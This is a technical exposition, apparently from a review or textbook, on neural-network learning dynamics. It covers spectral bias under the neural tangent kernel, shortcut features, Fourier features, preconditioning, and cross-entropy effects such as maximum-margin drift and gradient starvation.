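Researchers observed the learning order before they had the kernel explanation. In 2018, Xu reported that networks fitting one-dimensional functions and real data learned low frequencies before high ones. In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues found the same order in the Fourier spectra of ReLU networks and also found that low frequencies survived random perturbations better. They called the effect spectral bias, and Xu and colleagues called it the frequency principle.

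Cao and colleagues tested the kernel account directly by training a network of 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 points from the unit sphere in ten dimensions. The target was a sum of three spherical harmonics, of degrees 1, 2 and 4, and at each step they measured how much of the residual lay along each harmonic. The degree 1 component vanished first, then degree 2, then degree 4. On a logarithmic scale the curves were close to straight lines, as they should be if each component decays as a separate exponential.

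Giving the higher degrees larger coefficients in the target did not change the order. Larger starting errors change each component's share of the update but not the rate at which its error shrinks, so the result concerns only the order in which components finish.

Spherical harmonics are exact eigenfunctions only when the data cover the sphere evenly. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three uneven distributions. In one, three quarters of the points fell in one hemisphere, and the other two were stretched Gaussian clouds projected onto the sphere. Lower-degree harmonics still converged faster in all three.

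Uneven data change the rates, however. The kernel averages over training examples, so a region with three times as many examples gets three times the weight. A ripple confined to that region has roughly three times the eigenvalue of the same ripple in the sparser region. The network can therefore learn a high-frequency ripple where data are plentiful before a lower-frequency one where they are scarce.

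These measurements and the matching theorem of Cao and colleagues concern the error at the training points. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, asked whether a finite network also follows the kernel's order at inputs it has never seen. They compared its residual, as a function over the whole input space, with the ideal solution for infinite width and infinite data. Choose a stopping time T and a tolerance ε. If the width is of order T⁴/ε² and the number of examples of order T²/ε², ignoring logarithms, then at every time t up to T the average squared difference between the two is, with high probability, at most

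t² ε

For a leading block of components whose smallest eigenvalue is σ, the factor t² shrinks to [(1 − e^(−σt))/σ]², which never exceeds 1/σ². The guarantee is therefore tightest for the components that are learned first.

The theorem covers deep networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and the width need only grow in proportion to the number of examples. It requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, and an initial output of exactly zero. Slow components also require much wider networks for the guarantee to hold. Learning all components with eigenvalues down to σ takes a time of order 1/σ, and the sufficient width then grows as σ^(−8), so an eigenvalue ten times smaller requires a hundred million times the width. Actual networks presumably need much less. Bowman and Montúfar describe their result as being about the beginning of training, since the kernel of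 a real network may later adapt to the target.

### A large eigenvalue can belong to a shortcut

"Low frequency" here means that the output changes slowly as the input changes, regardless of whether the function depends on coarse or fine detail within an image. A classifier that responds to a tiny patch in the corner of a picture may be computing a very simple function of the pixels, and if the patch predicts the label on most training examples, the network can learn that function early. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut when it stops predicting the label outside the training set.

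Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out when this happens for a linear network, whose kernel is proportional to the inner product of the two inputs. Their data form clusters. If the cluster means μ_k are at right angles to one another, the component along the mean of cluster k has eigenvalue

λ_k = s² + π_k ‖μ_k‖²

where π_k is the fraction of the data in the cluster and s² is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with means of length 1 and s² = 0.1. If one holds 95% of the data and the other 5%, the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15. The component of the larger cluster is learned seven times faster, and nothing in the calculation depends on whether that cluster's distinguishing feature is the one the designer wanted.

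The larger cluster also keeps more influence at the end. In the best linear fit under squared error, the weight on component k has size

π_k ‖μ_k‖ / (s² + π_k ‖μ_k‖²)

which is 0.90 for the large cluster and 0.33 for the small one. With no variance inside the clusters, both would be 1. This imbalance is not caused by the order of learning, since the formula describes the optimum whichever way training reaches it. Speed and final influence can even come apart. A long mean vector raises the eigenvalue, but once the variance is small it lowers the final weight.

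Lim and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in nonlinear networks. For a labelling g of the training images, they define its availability as

gᵀK g / (‖g‖² ‖K‖_F)

where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This is an average eigenvalue, weighted by how much of g lies in each component, and it is high when g lies mostly along the top eigenvectors. For a network whose initial output is zero, it is proportional to the rate at which training would begin to remove the error if g were the target.

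In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a residual image network pretrained on the large ImageNet collection, to tell the two kinds apart. On balanced test images, it correctly classified 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land. From these predictions they constructed a shortcut label, "waterbird on water", which agrees with the true label on 98.7% of the training images.

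After 1,000 updates under squared error, the shortcut label was more available than the true label by 0.018 on Waterbirds, with a spread of 0.008 over five runs. The gap was 0.026 ± 0.009 on a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognize blond hair and most blond people were women, and 0.083 ± 0.004 on handwritten digits whose colour almost perfectly predicted the label. Under cross-entropy, the Waterbirds gap of 0.015 was smaller than its spread of 0.045, so that result is weak evidence. The gaps on the two photographic datasets are modest because the shortcut and true labels are almost identical.

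The link between shortcuts and top eigenvectors depends on the initial weights. In another task, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch had higher availability for the colour-based label and relied on it. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which had already learned from pictures of cats and dogs, had higher availability for the true label and relied on that. With the same data and architecture, changing the initial weights reversed the order of the two labels.

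Availability can also fail to identify a shortcut. When Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds and trained a network from scratch, it first classified everything as a landbird, the majority class. The label based purely on background had lower availability than the true label throughout training, yet the final predictions matched the background label more closely. The kernels of these networks also change during training, so the measurements link shortcuts to top eigenvectors but don't show that a fixed kernel would have produced the same classifiers.

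### Reshaping the spectrum

If eigenvalues cause the order, changing them should change the order. Networks that take a point's coordinates and return, for example, an image's brightness there are convenient for testing this, because fine detail in the image is high frequency in the function they learn. These networks learn fine detail slowly, and a common remedy is to replace the coordinates x with Fourier features, the values cos(b·x) and sin(b·x) for many randomly drawn frequency vectors b.

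Wang, Wang and Perdikaris (2020), in *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks*, solve the smallest case. There is one frequency b, x runs from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only the output weights. The kernel is cos(b(x − x')), and it has just two nonzero eigenvalues,

λ = (1 ± sin(b)/b) / 2

whose eigenfunctions are waves of frequency b. For b = 50π, which means 25 complete waves, both eigenvalues equal ½. A frequency that an ordinary network would reach very late is now the first thing learned. It is also the only thing learned, since every other eigenvalue is zero.

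Drawing many frequencies from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ gives a compromise. The average of the cosines approaches exp(−σ²(x − x')²/2), a Gaussian kernel, and on an interval much longer than 1/σ its eigenvalue at frequency ω is proportional to exp(−ω²/2σ²). A wave at frequency σ/2 has 88% of the eigenvalue of the lowest frequencies, one at 2σ has 14%, and one at 4σ has 0.03%. The network therefore still learns low frequencies first, but these Fourier features flatten the spectrum up to about σ and make it drop steeply beyond that, so the choice of σ determines which details the network can learn in reasonable time.

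The initial weights have a similar effect in networks with sine activations. Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik (2025), in *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network*, computed the kernel's eigenvectors for such a network and found that they oscillate faster as the eigenvalues fall, much like Fourier waves. They also showed that the mean eigenvalue changes with depth according to a factor that multiplies the squared size of the gradients at each layer. Under the original initialization scheme for sine networks, this factor is about 1.2 and the mean eigenvalue grows exponentially with depth. Under PyTorch's default scheme, it is about ⅓ and the mean eigenvalue levels off. If the factor is exactly 1, theory predicts growth in proportion to depth.

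A larger mean eigenvalue speeds up training, but the order in which components are learned changes only when the ratios between eigenvalues change. The weight scaling of Yeom and colleagues, which enlarges the initial weights of sine networks, seems to do some of both. When they separated its effects, they found that larger gradients in the early layers gave a mild speedup, while most of the gain came from an initial function with more high-frequency content.

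Yeom and colleagues report that larger scaling factors speed up training but worsen the network's predictions between training points, although moderate factors do little harm. Combette and colleagues found that exponential growth of the eigenvalues in their deep networks coincided with noisy high-frequency patterns that were absent from the target.

The bias towards smooth functions can be useful. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, trained small networks to reconstruct correlation functions from theoretical physics, using only a symmetry condition, the function's behaviour near one end of the interval and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet these requirements, yet the networks came within a few percent of the known answers, apparently because training favours smooth functions and the physical ones are unusually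 smooth. Tanh and another smooth activation worked better than ReLU, which is consistent with the eigenvalues of smooth kernels falling more steeply. Polynomial fits with suitably chosen suppression of the high-order terms also worked in the examples the researchers tried, so the success is probably due to smoothness rather than anything peculiar to neural networks.

### Reweighting the loss

Another way to alter the order is to make some errors count for more. If W is a diagonal matrix of weights on the examples, the equation becomes

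dr/dt = −K W r

and the rates are now the eigenvalues of KW. If the examples do not affect one another, each weight simply multiplies the speed of its own example. If they do, the gain can be disappointing. Take the two similar inputs from the beginning, whose rates are 1.8 and 0.2. Giving the first example four times the weight raises the fast rate to 4.69 but the slow one only to 0.31. However large the weight becomes, the slow rate never exceeds 0.36. The heavily weighted output stays pinned to its target, and holding it there undoes 64% of every correction to the other.

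Reweighting is a standard tool for physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation. Their loss has one term for violations of the equation and another for errors at the boundary, and the weights on the terms act like separate learning rates. Wang, Wang and Perdikaris give an example of what can go wrong without such help. They trained a network with five layers of 200 units to solve an equation whose solution is

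u(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.1 sin(50πx)

After ten million steps with Adam, a widely used optimizer, the network still had the wrong solution. Capacity was not the obstacle, because a conventional network can easily fit this function when trained directly on enough of its values. The fast wave was not too faint either, because the equation involves the second derivative, which multiplies each wave by its squared frequency, so the fast wave contributes 62.5 times as much to the right-hand side as the slow one. The remaining explanations are spectral bias and an imbalance between the two terms of the loss, and this run isn't enough to tell them apart.

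Newer methods combine several remedies. In *GAC-PINN*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2026) use Fourier features, which they call a spectral preconditioner, together with training points that concentrate where the solution is steep and a design that satisfies the boundary conditions exactly. The relative error was about 0.017% on a standard equation for fluid flow with shocks and 0.18% on one for separating materials. These errors were measured with all the remedies combined, so they are weak evidence for the Fourier features alone.

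### Preconditioning the gradient

The order can also change while the network, its kernel and the loss all stay the same. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇f(x_j), so that K = JJᵀ/n. A preconditioner P is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before each step:

dθ/dt = −(1/n) P Jᵀ r

dr/dt = −(1/n) J P Jᵀ r

Ordinary gradient flow has P equal to the identity, which gives back dr/dt = −K r. Natural gradient descent uses the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which under squared error is JᵀJ/n (or its pseudoinverse, if there are more parameters than examples). If K is invertible, everything in front of r then cancels and leaves

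dr/dt = −r

Every component now shrinks at the same rate, so all the residual shares and update shares keep their initial values. This shows that the emphasis shifts because training follows the plain gradient through a kernel with unequal eigenvalues, and that the unequal eigenvalues alone are not enough to shift it.

Inverting very small eigenvalues is unstable, so a common fix is to add a constant δ to all the eigenvalues before inverting. Component i then shrinks at rate λ_i/(λ_i + δ). Components with eigenvalues far above δ shrink at nearly the same rate, while those far below it keep their old order. For the three MNIST eigenvalues from the previous section, setting δ = 0.001 gives rates of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.44. The fastest component now shrinks 2.2 times as fast as the slowest, compared with 59 times before.

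Adam and Muon, a newer optimizer, also rescale the gradient, but they act on the parameters rather than on the components of the function. Adam divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update has about equal strength in all its directions. Because these adjustments depend on the current gradient, the components no longer evolve independently, and the matrix multiplying r can change even when K is constant.

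An idealized case shows how the order could change. Suppose each component depends on its own parameter and, as in a simplified Adam without averaging, every parameter moves at the same speed regardless of the size of its gradient. The error in component i then falls at a steady speed proportional to √λ_i and reaches zero after a time proportional to |a_i|/√λ_i. For the two largest MNIST eigenvalues, the ratio between the rates shrinks from 42 to 6.5, so component 2 finishes first if component 1 starts with more than 6.5 times as much error.

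Each parameter in a real network affects many components, so this calculation does not predict what Adam does in a large network. The available runs suggest that Adam leaves much of the bias in place. Ghosh and colleagues trained with Adam and still obtained smooth functions, and the failed physics-informed network was also trained with Adam.

### Large steps can put the top component last

The rule that components with larger eigenvalues are learned first also assumes small steps. With finite steps, each step multiplies a component's error by 1 − ηλ_i, so the components learned fastest are those for which this factor is closest to zero. If λ_i = 1/η, the error disappears in a single step. If λ_i is larger, the component overshoots its target and its error changes sign at every step.

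The table compares the size of the error left after ten steps for a small step size, η = 0.1/λ_1, and one just below the stability limit, η = 1.9/λ_1.

| Eigenvalue, relative to the largest | Small step (0.1/λ_1) | Large step (1.9/λ_1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.53 | 58% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 83% |

The component with the largest eigenvalue shrinks by 10% per step at both step sizes. That is the fastest rate at the small step size, but at the large one, every other component whose eigenvalue is more than about 5% of the largest shrinks faster. For example, a component with a tenth of the largest eigenvalue shrinks by 19% per step.

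The usual order holds as long as the learning rate η is at most 1/λ_1. Above that, components with eigenvalues between 2/η − λ_1 and λ_1 shrink faster than the top one. Whether this matters depends on the gaps in the spectrum. The second MNIST eigenvalue is only 2.4% of the first, so the second component overtakes the first only if the learning rate is within about 2% of the stability limit. Jacot and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 in that experiment, far too low for a reversal, since the limit is about 44.

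The constant step size with the best guaranteed speed for all components together is a large one, 2/(λ_1 + λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. At this step size, the components with the largest and smallest eigenvalues shrink at the same rate, and those in between shrink faster. The fixed-length steps that Lavie and colleagues analysed also raise the effective learning rate towards the stability limit late in training, so the components with the largest eigenvalues can shrink fastest at first and the order can change later, even though the kernel stays the same.

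## What changes when the loss is cross-entropy?

The separate exponentials derived so far require squared error as well as a fixed kernel. Under squared error, moving an output by one unit always changes its error signal by one unit. Under cross-entropy, moving an output from 0 to 1 changes the predicted probability, and therefore the error signal, by 0.23, while moving it from 5 to 6 changes them by only 0.004. This nonlinearity makes the components interact even if the kernel never changes, and it can reverse the direction of the shift in emphasis.

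### An equation for the error signal

Take two classes, labelled 0 and 1. The predicted probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the error signal is g = p − y. The kernel equation df/dt = −K g still holds. Since p changes by p(1 − p) per unit of output, the chain rule gives

dg/dt = −D K g

where D is a diagonal matrix with the entry p_j(1 − p_j) for example j. Under squared error D is the identity. (With more than two classes, each entry becomes a small matrix that also links the outputs for different classes.)

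K is constant here, but DK changes during training. Each diagonal entry of D is ¼ when the predicted probability for that example is ½, and approaches zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. If all outputs start at zero, D starts as ¼ times the identity. The components of the outputs along K's eigenvectors therefore evolve separately at first, as they would under squared error with targets of +2 and −2, but at a quarter of the speed. Once the diagonal entries of D differ, the components no longer evolve separately.

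The two-point kernel with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it shows the effect. Let both labels be 1, and let the outputs be 0 and 3, so the entries of D are 0.25 and 0.045. Write γ_1 and γ_2 for the components of the error signal along the shared and opposed patterns, whose eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. In this basis D has their average, 0.148, on the diagonal and half their difference, 0.102, off it:

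dγ_1/dt = −0.148 × 1.5 γ_1 − 0.102 × 0.5 γ_2

dγ_2/dt = −0.102 × 1.5 γ_1 − 0.148 × 0.5 γ_2

The terms with 0.102 couple components that evolve independently under squared error. In the second equation, the shared component affects the opposed component with a coefficient of 0.154, about twice the opposed component's coefficient on itself, 0.074. A component that is missing from the error signal can therefore appear later, which is impossible under squared error with a fixed kernel.

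At this moment, the patterns that decay independently are the eigenvectors of DK. Their rates are 0.263 and 0.032, down from 0.375 and 0.125 when both outputs were zero. The faster pattern is now almost entirely an error on the first example.

The update share still applies under cross-entropy, because the average loss still falls at the rate (1/n) Σ_i λ_i γ_i². However, individual terms in this sum can now grow, whereas under squared error they can only shrink. For example, if the outputs are 0 and −3 and both labels are still 1, the second example is confidently wrong, so its error signal is large (0.95) but changes slowly. The first example's error signal falls quickly, so the difference between the two widens, and the opposed component initially grows at a rate of 42% per unit of time. The sum still never rises, since its derivative is proportional to −(Kg)ᵀD(Kg).

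### Confident examples lose their weight

An example's margin m is its output if the label is 1 and the negative of its output if the label is 0. A positive margin means a correct classification. The example's weight in the gradient is the size of its error signal, 1/(1 + e^m).

| Margin | Weight under cross-entropy | Entry of D | Residual under squared error (targets ±1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 4 |
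| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 5 |

Under cross-entropy, an example at margin 6 has about a two-hundredth of the weight of one at margin 0. Squared error would give the same example a large error, because its output is five units beyond the target, and would pull the output back. Cross-entropy keeps pushing a correct output further in the same direction, but more weakly as the margin grows.

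For a single example with kernel value k, the margin obeys dm/dt = k/(1 + e^m). Starting from m = 0, the solution is

m + e^m = 1 + kt

The margin starts at 0, reaches 3 at kt = 22, and reaches 6 at kt = 408. Late in training, the margin is about ln(kt) and the weight is about 1/(kt). With squared error, the residual would by then have shrunk to e^(−kt) times its initial value.

### The slow drift to the maximum margin

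With many examples, the unequal weights determine where training ends up. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers on fixed features. A network with a frozen kernel is equivalent to such a classifier if its initial output is zero. They assumed that the data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier on these features classifies every training example correctly. This holds for any labels if the frozen kernel's eigenvalues are all positive.

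On such data the loss has no minimum at finite weights, since scaling up a correct classifier always lowers it. For small enough steps, Soudry and colleagues proved that the weight vector behaves as

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. It points in the maximum-margin direction, which gives the largest smallest margin for weights of a fixed length. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than ln ln t.

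This follows from the weights in the table. As all margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to outweigh the rest exponentially, so the gradient becomes a combination of these examples, called support vectors. Suppose K has 1 and 4 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it, and both labels are 1. Training on the first example raises the second output 1.5 times as much as the first, so their margins grow like ln t and 1.5 ln t. Their weights fall like t^(−1) and t^(−1.5), so the second example gradually stops affecting training.

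The classifier approaches the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance between the current direction and the final one falls only like 1/ln t. Halving the distance that remains after 10,000 steps takes about 100 million steps, by which time the loss has fallen by another factor of 10,000. The classifier's direction can therefore keep changing long after the loss appears to have converged. Soudry and colleagues restrict the result to gradient descent and warn that adaptive optimizers such as Adam change the implicit bias, although other researchers later proved similar maximum-margin behaviour for Adam.

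The squared length of the weights is proportional to Σ_i (f · v_i)²/λ_i, where f is the list of outputs. The maximum-margin solution therefore uses components with small eigenvalues only as much as is needed to bring the hardest examples up to the common margin. By contrast, training with squared error, given enough time, fits every component of the targets exactly.

Late in training under squared error, the update shares keep shifting towards the component with the smallest eigenvalue among those still in error. Under cross-entropy on separable data, the shares instead settle at constant values if every example is a support vector. The outputs then become proportional to the labels (written as +1 and −1), and the error signal becomes proportional to K⁻¹ applied to those labels. This makes the update share of component i proportional to the squared label component divided by λ_i.

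This can shift emphasis toward the component with the larger eigenvalue. In the earlier example of a kernel with 0.5 off the diagonal, suppose both labels are 1 and the outputs start at 0 and 3. The shared component, which has the larger eigenvalue, starts with 59% of the error signal's squared norm and 81% of the progress. Numerical integration shows that these shares rise to 87% and 95% by about t = 350, when the first margin reaches 6, and then approach 100%. This happens because the two margins converge, so the error signals become equal and point in the same direction, which is the shared pattern. Under squared error, emphasis would end on the opposed pattern. It would also end there under cross-entropy if the labels differed, so under this loss the labels help to determine the direction of the drift throughout training.

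### Gradient starvation

If examples lose weight once the network classifies them confidently, a feature learned early could hinder the learning of other features in those examples. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their model, every example of a class contains feature 1 and only a fraction q also contains feature 2. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so feature 2 alone is enough to identify the class. They proved that, under mild assumptions on the initial weights, the output for an input containing only feature 2 is at most q times the output for one containing only feature 1. When q = 0.1, a network that is 99.99% confident given only feature 1 is at most 72% confident given only feature 2.

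Most of this gap comes from rarity. If all examples kept equal weights, feature 2 would receive a fraction q of the updates and its output would be exactly q times as large. Starvation is the additional shortfall that arises because examples containing both features reach high margins sooner and then receive less weight.

The same researchers brightened pictures of dogs, darkened pictures of cats and trained a network to tell them apart. It classified all the modified test images correctly but only 43.2% of the unmodified ones. The network evidently relied on brightness, though a network trained with another loss might have failed the same way because of a feature it learned early.

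In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition for networks with a fixed kernel. Their "features" are the components of K with the signs flipped on negatively labelled examples, and the squared strength s_i² of a feature is its eigenvalue (times n, in the notation used here). The response z_i is the part of the list of margins that lies along feature i. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i lowers the response to j at the end of training:

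dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

where the star marks the optimum. To guarantee a finite optimum they add a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the squared length of the parameters.

Their second theorem proves that starvation occurs with two features of strengths s_1 > s_2 and a small coupling δ. With δ = 0, each feature belongs to a single example, so the features don't interact. With a small positive δ, the stronger feature also helps slightly with the other example, and the response to the weaker feature falls as the stronger one gets stronger. The derivative of that response with respect to the stronger feature's strength is proportional to −δ. If δ were negative, so that the stronger feature hurt the other example, the same formula would give a positive derivative. Unequal strengths are therefore not sufficient for starvation, because the stronger feature must also help with the weaker feature's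 example.

The proof replaces the parameters with one "dual" variable per example, which at the optimum equals the weight 1/(1 + e^m). It then approximates one term and analyses gradient ascent on these variables. Pezeshki and colleagues note that this ascent and training on the parameters end at the same point but need not follow the same path. The theorem therefore concerns the final balance between features under a ridge penalty, not how fast the network learns them. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), which uses starvation to explain why image networks rely on coarse patterns, likewise observes that the 2020 work does not explicitly show gradients diminishing during training.

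### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling as a remedy. It replaces the ridge penalty with a penalty on the outputs, (c/2)‖f‖². The kernel then cancels in the dual equations, so each example's dual variable is independent of the others.

What the penalty does to the fixed-kernel training path is less dramatic. Each example now has its own best margin, the solution of

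1/(1 + e^m) = c m

and this is the same for every example. For c = 0.01 it is about 3.4. If the network can reach that margin everywhere, D becomes a multiple of the identity near the optimum, and the components of K separate again, each with a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Spectral decoupling therefore gives cross-entropy something like the finite targets of squared error. It removes the interaction between components near the end of training but leaves the slow ones as slow, relative to the fast ones, as the kernel makes them.

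The experiments used ordinary networks whose kernels were free to change, so they test the remedy rather than the theorem.

- In a version of MNIST with coloured digits, colour agreed with the label on 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% with plain cross-entropy to 68.4% with spectral decoupling. Noise in the labels limits any method to 75%, and a network trained on grey images reached 73.0%.
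- On the blond-hair task with celebrity faces, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training set, accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.
- On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy under deliberately misleading perturbations rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, with no loss on clean images.

To check what the networks had learned from the coloured digits, Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour. Both networks still based their predictions on the colour, and both scored 9.4%. The plain network made these predictions with complete confidence, while the one trained with spectral decoupling did not. Spectral decoupling had preserved the colour feature but allowed the digit's shape to override it.

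The penalty would achieve less in practice than these gains suggest. For the coloured digits, the researchers chose the settings with access to the test distribution, as they did for the competing methods. The result on faces required a variant with four separately tuned constants. The plain baseline was also weak, as a later comparison by another group showed.

### A rival explanation

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute the same failures to the maximum margin itself. Their main example is a linear classifier, so its kernel is exactly constant. The input has 300 coordinates. One, the perfect feature, always equals the label (+1 or −1). Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large as the perfect feature and agrees with the label on 90% of the training examples but 10% of the test examples. The other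 298 are random noise.

After 50,000 passes over 1,000 training examples, the classifier got every training example right, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%. A classifier using only the perfect feature would have scored 100% on both the training and test sets.

The maximum-margin classifier can depend more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature because the shortcut needs a smaller weight. Reaching margin 1 with the perfect feature takes a weight of 1. On the 90% of examples where the shortcut is right, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut is enough, and its squared length is a hundredth as large. The classifier can memorize the other 10% using the noise coordinates, because with enough of them each example has a nearly unique noise pattern. Puli and colleagues proved that the classifier depends more on the shortcut if the exceptions are few enough, the noise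 has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even with fewer parameters than examples.

They also proved that in this task, again with fewer parameters than examples, any classifier that gives all training examples the same margin must use only the perfect feature. A model trained to convergence on squared error with targets of ±1 would therefore use only the perfect feature, since zero squared error means a margin of exactly 1 on every example. The features and the kernel are the same under both losses, so the choice of loss determines which feature the final classifier uses.

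The 2020 theorem doesn't cover this task. When the coupling is small, the theorem applies only if different examples have almost orthogonal features, but here two examples that share both a label and a shortcut value often have an inner product above 100. Spectral decoupling still reaches 100% test accuracy. Puli and colleagues conclude that it works by equalizing margins. The equation for the best margin under spectral decoupling supports this, because the solution is the same for every example, whatever the coupling. Three other losses that Puli and colleagues designed to discourage large margins also outperformed plain cross-entropy in all their image and text experiments, as we would expect if equal margins explain the improvement.

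Tuning the baseline removes much of spectral decoupling's earlier gain on faces, though the penalty still helps. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of plain cross-entropy and obtained 72.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 81.4% for spectral decoupling, averaged over two runs each. That is a gap of about 9 points, down from 43 in the 2020 comparison. On Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, the figures were 70.8% and 80.5%.

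The maximum-margin and starvation explanations overlap because both start from the fact that, under cross-entropy, an example's weight shrinks once its margin is large, regardless of what produced the margin. The maximum-margin explanation is better supported for the linear task because it predicts the failure there, while the starvation theorem does not apply. Neither theorem covers deep networks with changing kernels.

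### Competition without cross-entropy

Features can also compete under squared error. Suppose a linear model starts with zero weights and has two measured features, which equal the label times b_1 and b_2 on every example. Both weights are updated from the same residual, in proportion to b_1 and b_2. Each feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its value, so the final contributions are in the ratio b_1² to b_2². With b_1 = 3 and b_2 = 1, the first feature supplies 90% of the output and the second 10%. Increasing b_1 reduces the second feature's contribution further. Cross-entropy divides the output between the features in the same way.

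In the kernel, these two features form a single component because they produce the same pattern over the training examples. The 2020 definition of starvation compares different components, and squared error produces no starvation between them, because with a fixed kernel the final response to component j depends only on that component's eigenvalue, its part of the target and any ridge penalty. Pezeshki and colleagues conjectured that the absence of starvation might explain why some classifiers trained with squared error are more robust. This absence is exact for components of a fixed kernel but not for features that a person would name, since several of those can share one component.

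The term "gradient starvation" has since been used more loosely. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026), a study of how language models learn long-range dependencies, applies it to a quadratic approximation of the loss in which some directions are much more curved than others. Learning is slow along directions with low curvature, but no direction affects another, so the paper is describing spectral bias. A component that is slow in this sense catches up if training continues, whereas one that is starved in the 2020 sense remains weaker at the optimum.

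### How long can the kernel stay fixed?

These calculations all hold K constant, an assumption that is harder to justify under cross-entropy. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues requires the accumulated error signal to stay bounded as the network widens. For a single example, this total equals m/k, the margin divided by the kernel value, because the margin grows at k times the size of the error signal. On separable data the margin grows like ln t, so the total is finite up to any fixed time but increases without limit as training continues.

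The growth is slow enough that a wide network's kernel stays nearly constant for a long time. The parameters travel a distance of about ‖ŵ‖ ln t, and the curvature of a network of width m is of order 1/√m, which suggests a kernel drift of order ‖ŵ‖ ln t/√m. On this rough estimate, quadrupling the width squares the time before the kernel has changed by a given amount. That time is shorter when the labels need components with small eigenvalues, because such labels make ŵ long.

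Yu and colleagues prove by contradiction that this period ends at any finite width. If the kernel stayed close to its limit forever, its smallest eigenvalue would stay above zero, the outputs at all training points would go to infinity, and the parameter changes needed to produce them would make the kernel diverge. At some time the kernel must therefore differ from its limit by at least λ_0/(2n²), where λ_0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix before division by n. This bound is tiny for large training sets, so it gives little idea of how large the gap usually becomes.

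Yu and colleagues trained a network of width 2,000 on alternating labels at six points around a circle, and its kernel diverged visibly over 10,000 passes through the data. Alternating labels are the highest frequency that six points can carry, so they probably depend on a small eigenvalue and make the kernel diverge faster. The kernel also diverged in a network of width 500 trained for 100,000 passes to separate odd from even MNIST digits. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the kernel goes to infinity in general, and how fast.

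Plenk and colleagues prevent this by keeping the outputs finite. Their penalty on the distance from the initial parameters, with strength β, changes the fixed-kernel equation to

df/dt = −K g − β(f − f_0)

Training now stops at finite outputs, where the push from the errors balances the pull back towards f_0. Label smoothing instead replaces the targets 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05. The best output is then ln 19, or about 2.9, and the error signal decays exponentially near it instead of like 1/t. There, p(1 − p) is 0.0475 for every example, so the components of K again decay independently, each at 0.0475 times its squared-error rate.

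Under either condition, the gap between the network and its linearization shrinks like 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. Plenk and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even MNIST task under both conditions. With label smoothing alone, the kernel moved noticeably from its initial value before settling. Their theory also requires greater width in this case as the targets approach 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, the kernel hardly moved, even in a fairly narrow network.

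## Does the order of learning affect the final model?

Under squared error, a network with a fixed kernel ends at the same function whatever order it learns the components in, if the kernel's eigenvalues are all positive and training runs to convergence. The order matters when training stops earlier, as it usually does, or when the training data change partway through.

### The end point

Let f_0(X) be the list of initial outputs at the training inputs. As t goes to infinity, every exponential in the formula for f_t(x) vanishes and leaves

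f_∞(x) = k(x) · K⁻¹y + [f_0(x) − k(x) · K⁻¹f_0(X)]

The first term is the kernel regression solution. Jacot and colleagues derive the formula and identify this term as the limit of kernel ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero. The term in brackets is what remains of the initial function. It is zero at every training input and varies elsewhere with the random initialization.

The formula contains no time or decay rates. The eigenvalues still enter through K⁻¹, but they only determine how much a correction at the training points changes the prediction at x.

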